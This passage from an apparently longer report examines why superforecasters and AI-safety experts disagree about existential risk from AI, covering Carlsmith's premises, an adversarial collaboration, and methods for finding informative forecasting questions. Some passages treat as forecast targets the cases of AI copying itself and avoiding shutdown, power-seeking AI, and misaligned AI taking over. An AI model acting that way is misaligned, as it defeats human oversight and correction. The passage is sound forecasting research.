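The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises. They thought powerful AI was more likely to arrive and harder to make safe. Multiplying their first four figures gives about a 10% chance that power-seeking AI systems will cause a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, close to Carlsmith's 14%.

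Most of the gap comes from the fifth premise. Carlsmith gave a 40% chance that a disaster of this size would lead to a permanent loss of human power, and the superforecasters gave 5%. If they had accepted his figure for this premise, the product of their estimates would have risen from 0.2% to 1.7%. Research on how difficult it is to build safe AI would therefore do little to settle this dispute, while evidence about whether people could regain control after a major failure would do much more.

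The sixth premise, that a future under AI control would be a catastrophe, is partly about values. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on debates about AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast, sorts the points of contention into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. The sixth premise is largely moral, unlike the causal question of whether damage would spread. Carlsmith was reluctant to defer to superforecasters on this premise, and a good record of predicting elections doesn't make someone an authority on which futures are worth having. Without the sixth premise, however, the two products still differ, at 5.4% and 0.5%.

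A small example shows how the superforecasters' medians can multiply to 0.2% when their median overall answer was 1%. Suppose three people consider an argument with two steps:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Own total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Ben | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Cara | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| **Median** | **10%** | **10%** | **9%** |

The medians for the two steps multiply to 1%, but the median total is 9%. Ann and Ben each doubt only one step, while the two medians match the answers of someone who doubts both. With other numbers, the product of the medians could be too high instead. The superforecasters may also have given overall answers that didn't match their own figures for the steps, as Kokotajlo did. Good Judgment asked them in its survey whether multiplying the probabilities of the premises had lowered their answers.

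In answer to further questions, the superforecasters gave a median 40% chance of AGI by 2070, although they gave 80% to Carlsmith's first premise, which describes similar systems. Carlsmith noted that the definitions differ but wondered whether they differ enough to explain the gap. If AGI does arrive by 2070, the superforecasters put the chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 at 6%. That is six times their figure for Carlsmith's scenario, but the question assumed AGI and allowed another 130 years for a catastrophe to happen.

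Carlsmith became slightly less confident in his own view. The reviews he had read didn't persuade him, and he had already allowed for many thoughtful people being less worried than he was. He accepted that if higher figures from the superforecasters would have made him more worried, lower ones had to make him less worried. But he had thought lower figures were more likely, so they were weaker evidence than higher ones would have been.

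He also suspected that successful forecasters may be better mainly at judging how much each consideration matters, which is hard to put into an argument. If he is right, a written debate leaves out much of superforecasters' skill, and their failure to persuade him is only weak evidence that they are wrong.

### Eight weeks with an opponent

Rosenberg and colleagues ran an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why and what evidence would change their minds. In April and May 2023, 22 people spent eight weeks discussing whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and others who knew the subject well. Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended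 or approved many of this second group.

The organisers gave the sceptics a series of essays on AI by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, and most of the sceptics also questioned specialists from organisations including Google DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and each had to summarise the other's views. The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

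| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one mentioned something like a sceptic's argument, a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans appeared. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered theirs, not counting one who corrected a typing error.

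The two sides also disagreed about catastrophes less severe than extinction. The concerned group gave a median probability of 32% that AI would kill over 60% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, while the sceptics' median was 1%.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main cause either. In a survey at the end, the concerned participants summarised the sceptics' case much as the sceptics did: extinction would take many steps, killing everyone is hard, and most arguments for AI risk are theoretical. The sceptics also described most of the concerned group's case well, including the speed of recent progress and companies' incentives to be careless.

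A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project noticed that the sceptics' summaries of the concerned group's arguments left out the claim that survival requires many things to go right. That claim is close to Soares's complaint about Carlsmith's premises. Each group thought the outcome it considered unlikely would require many events to go a particular way, so being able to list the other side's arguments may not be enough to see the problem as that side does.

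The organisers had chosen people who were unlikely to change their minds. The sceptics had already heard four months of argument in the XPT, and the concerned participants had been recommended as good advocates of their view. Undecided people might have changed their views more. Adversarial collaborations also seldom produce a winner. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026), a survey of 29 scholars from 13 projects, found that the most common result was a deeper understanding of the problem. The survey covered only scholars who had completed a collaboration, so it may make the method look more productive than it is.

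### Agreement about the next thousand years

The groups' answers were much closer when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about more outcomes over the next thousand years. These included human extinction, an AI with the wrong goals halving the population, and AI reducing human well-being to below 4 out of 10. The median probability that at least one would happen was 40% in the concerned group and 30% among the sceptics.

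The question changed both the deadline and the list of outcomes, so it doesn't show how much each contributed to the agreement. But other answers suggest that timing matters a great deal. Both groups expected AI to surpass humans at more than 95% of economically useful mental work by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among sceptics and 88% in the concerned group. However, the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450.

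A sceptic can put the probability of AI catastrophe this century at 0.12% and still be seriously worried about AI. One sceptic said, "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". The practical disagreement is largely about urgency, because people who expect to have four more centuries can hope to learn from smaller failures first.

Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from what happened to large mammals on most continents after humans arrived, and gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments.

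Readers of the institute's summary disagreed about this last difference. One warned that it might be special pleading unless worried people reason the same way about other subjects. Another thought worried people had little choice, because anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen, while a sceptic can point to the historical record. A third replied that if a long argument fails to persuade people with good forecasting records, it probably isn't good enough. This reader added that believing in the danger gives AI safety researchers a flattering sense of their own importance.

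The XPT's superforecasters underestimated progress on AI tests, which weakens the third reader's point about forecasting records. Their resistance to the argument should still lower a reader's confidence in it, but by less than if they had forecast AI as accurately as elections.

Personality differences may also contribute to the disagreement. The sceptics spent longer on each question and were more likely to meet deadlines, and some early readers guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experiences. The institute has suggested studying this.

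### Finding questions that would change minds

People who can't persuade each other might still agree on which future events would be evidence for one side. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, describe a way to find such events:

1. An interviewer asks an expert for the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100.
2. The expert names an event, perhaps by 2030, that has at least a 10% chance of happening and would change that probability a lot.
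3. The expert gives the new probability if the event happens, then names a later event that would change it again.
4. The researchers turn each event into a precise forecasting question.

The result is a *conditional tree*, a branching diagram of events and the probabilities that follow from them. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each and offered $1,000 to anyone who supplied one of the best ideas. The interviews led to 75 questions.

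To compare the questions, the researchers calculated each one's *value of information*, which is how much a forecaster expects the answer to reduce their uncertainty about the catastrophe. A standard measure of uncertainty about an event with probability *p* is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*).

A forecaster's uncertainty about an event is zero at a probability of 0% or 100% and highest at 50%. In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030 at 35%.

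| What Alice knows | Chance of learning this | Her estimate | *H* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | | 20% | 0.500 |
| AI does this by 2030 | 35% | 28% | 0.593 |
| AI doesn't | 65% | 15.7% | 0.435 |

The average of the last two values of *H*, weighted by their chances, is 0.35 × 0.593 + 0.65 × 0.435 ≈ 0.490. The value of information is therefore about 0.010, or 2% of her original uncertainty. This is small, but Alice expects the answer to move her estimate by 5.6 percentage points on average, and few questions in the adversarial collaboration were more informative for the concerned group. An event that would alarm her much more could have a lower value if it almost certainly won't happen.

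McCaslin and colleagues compared some of the questions from their interviews with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites, using conditional forecasts from seven superforecasters and one forecaster with a comparable record. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative, a statistically significant difference. Among those resolving between 2050 and 2070, they were 11 times as informative, but this difference could have been due to chance.

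The most informative question overall was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and the response would be ineffective. Knowing the answer would resolve about 6% of the average forecaster's uncertainty. The most informative of the popular questions, whether OpenAI's "superalignment" research would succeed, would resolve about 0.3%.

Eight people is a very small sample, and forecasters had to make some of their judgements in a minute or less. The websites' users had also chosen questions that interested them, so their questions were a weak comparison for the interview questions. The forecasters only predicted how much they would change their minds, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking, as questions resolve in 2030, whether they really change them by those amounts. The method partly addresses Sempere's complaint about forecasts that affect no decision, because it at least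 selects questions that bear on the risk.

### How much of the gap the best questions would close

The answer to a question can inform two people without bringing their views closer, since it may worry both equally. In the adversarial collaboration, the organisers and participants considered about 250 ideas, looking for questions that would matter and narrow the disagreement.

One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%. If it happened, the median sceptic would raise their estimate of the probability of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. If it didn't, the concerned group would be slightly less worried, because AI would have improved for years without showing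 these abilities.

The organisers took a typical pair, one person from each side, and calculated how far apart the two would expect to be once they knew the answer to the question. The gap would shrink from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, a reduction of only about 5%.

The sceptics' low estimates make a large effect almost impossible. Someone who puts a risk at 0.1% can expect at most a 10% chance of ever raising it to 1%, since 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. Several surprises together might move people further, but the organisers didn't ask how participants would react to combinations of events.

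The groups also cared about different evidence. Apart from an economic-growth question with a 2070 deadline, the most informative question for each group was whether people it trusted would change their minds. If at least three of five named AI safety researchers halved their estimates by 2030, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25% to 6%, but the median sceptic's wouldn't change. The sceptics would learn most from whether the median XPT superforecaster came to put the probability of AI extinction at 5% or more. Participants may simply be deferring to people they trust, or they may assume that those people would only change their minds because of important new evidence.

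Several commonly debated questions made no difference to the typical member of either group. These included whether the US economy would grow by at least 4% a year on average until 2030, and whether the US government would require companies to test AI systems before deploying them.

These results are rough. The organisers asked almost the same question about self-copying AI twice, and the concerned group's median fell from 40% in a ten-minute forecast to 25% in one that took about an hour. Participants whose answers change that much with more thought may also react to the real event differently than they predicted.

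### Strong forecasters who disagree

Forecasters also disagree with one another. Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record in public competitions, put the chance of misaligned AI taking over by 2100 at 25%. *Misaligned* means that the AI pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Thirteen people contributed to the estimate, which the group published in September 2022, shortly before the XPT ended. The XPT's 88 superforecasters put the chance of AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13%.

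The two groups were forecasting different events. AI could take over without killing anyone, and Samotsvety assumed that no other catastrophe would come before AI became capable of taking over. Someone who thought only one takeover in 12 would kill a tenth of humanity could consistently give 25% to takeover and about 2% to AI killing that many people. That would be an unusually mild view of takeover, so the groups probably also disagree about how dangerous AI is.

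The XPT's figure comes from far more people than Samotsvety's 13, and they could earn a reward for predicting each other's views. Samotsvety's members may have spent longer thinking about AI, but they work together, so their answers are unlikely to be independent. The XPT's superforecasters didn't all agree either. At the first stage, one of them put the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 at about 22%, while the group's final median was one in a million.

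### Signs of convergence since 2023

Experts and superforecasters have recently given similar answers about AI progress. LEAP asked both groups to rate how important AI would be by 2040 on Silver's scale, and the difference between their averages shrank from 0.36 in the summer of 2025 to 0.17 nine months later. Their forecasts for METR's measure of software tasks in 2026 were almost identical.

This is weak evidence that they agree more about catastrophe. LEAP's members are not the people who disagreed in the XPT, and both sides in the adversarial collaboration already expected powerful AI by 2100 but disagreed enormously about the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) covers forecasts participants made in 2022, so it can't show whether any of them have changed their minds since.
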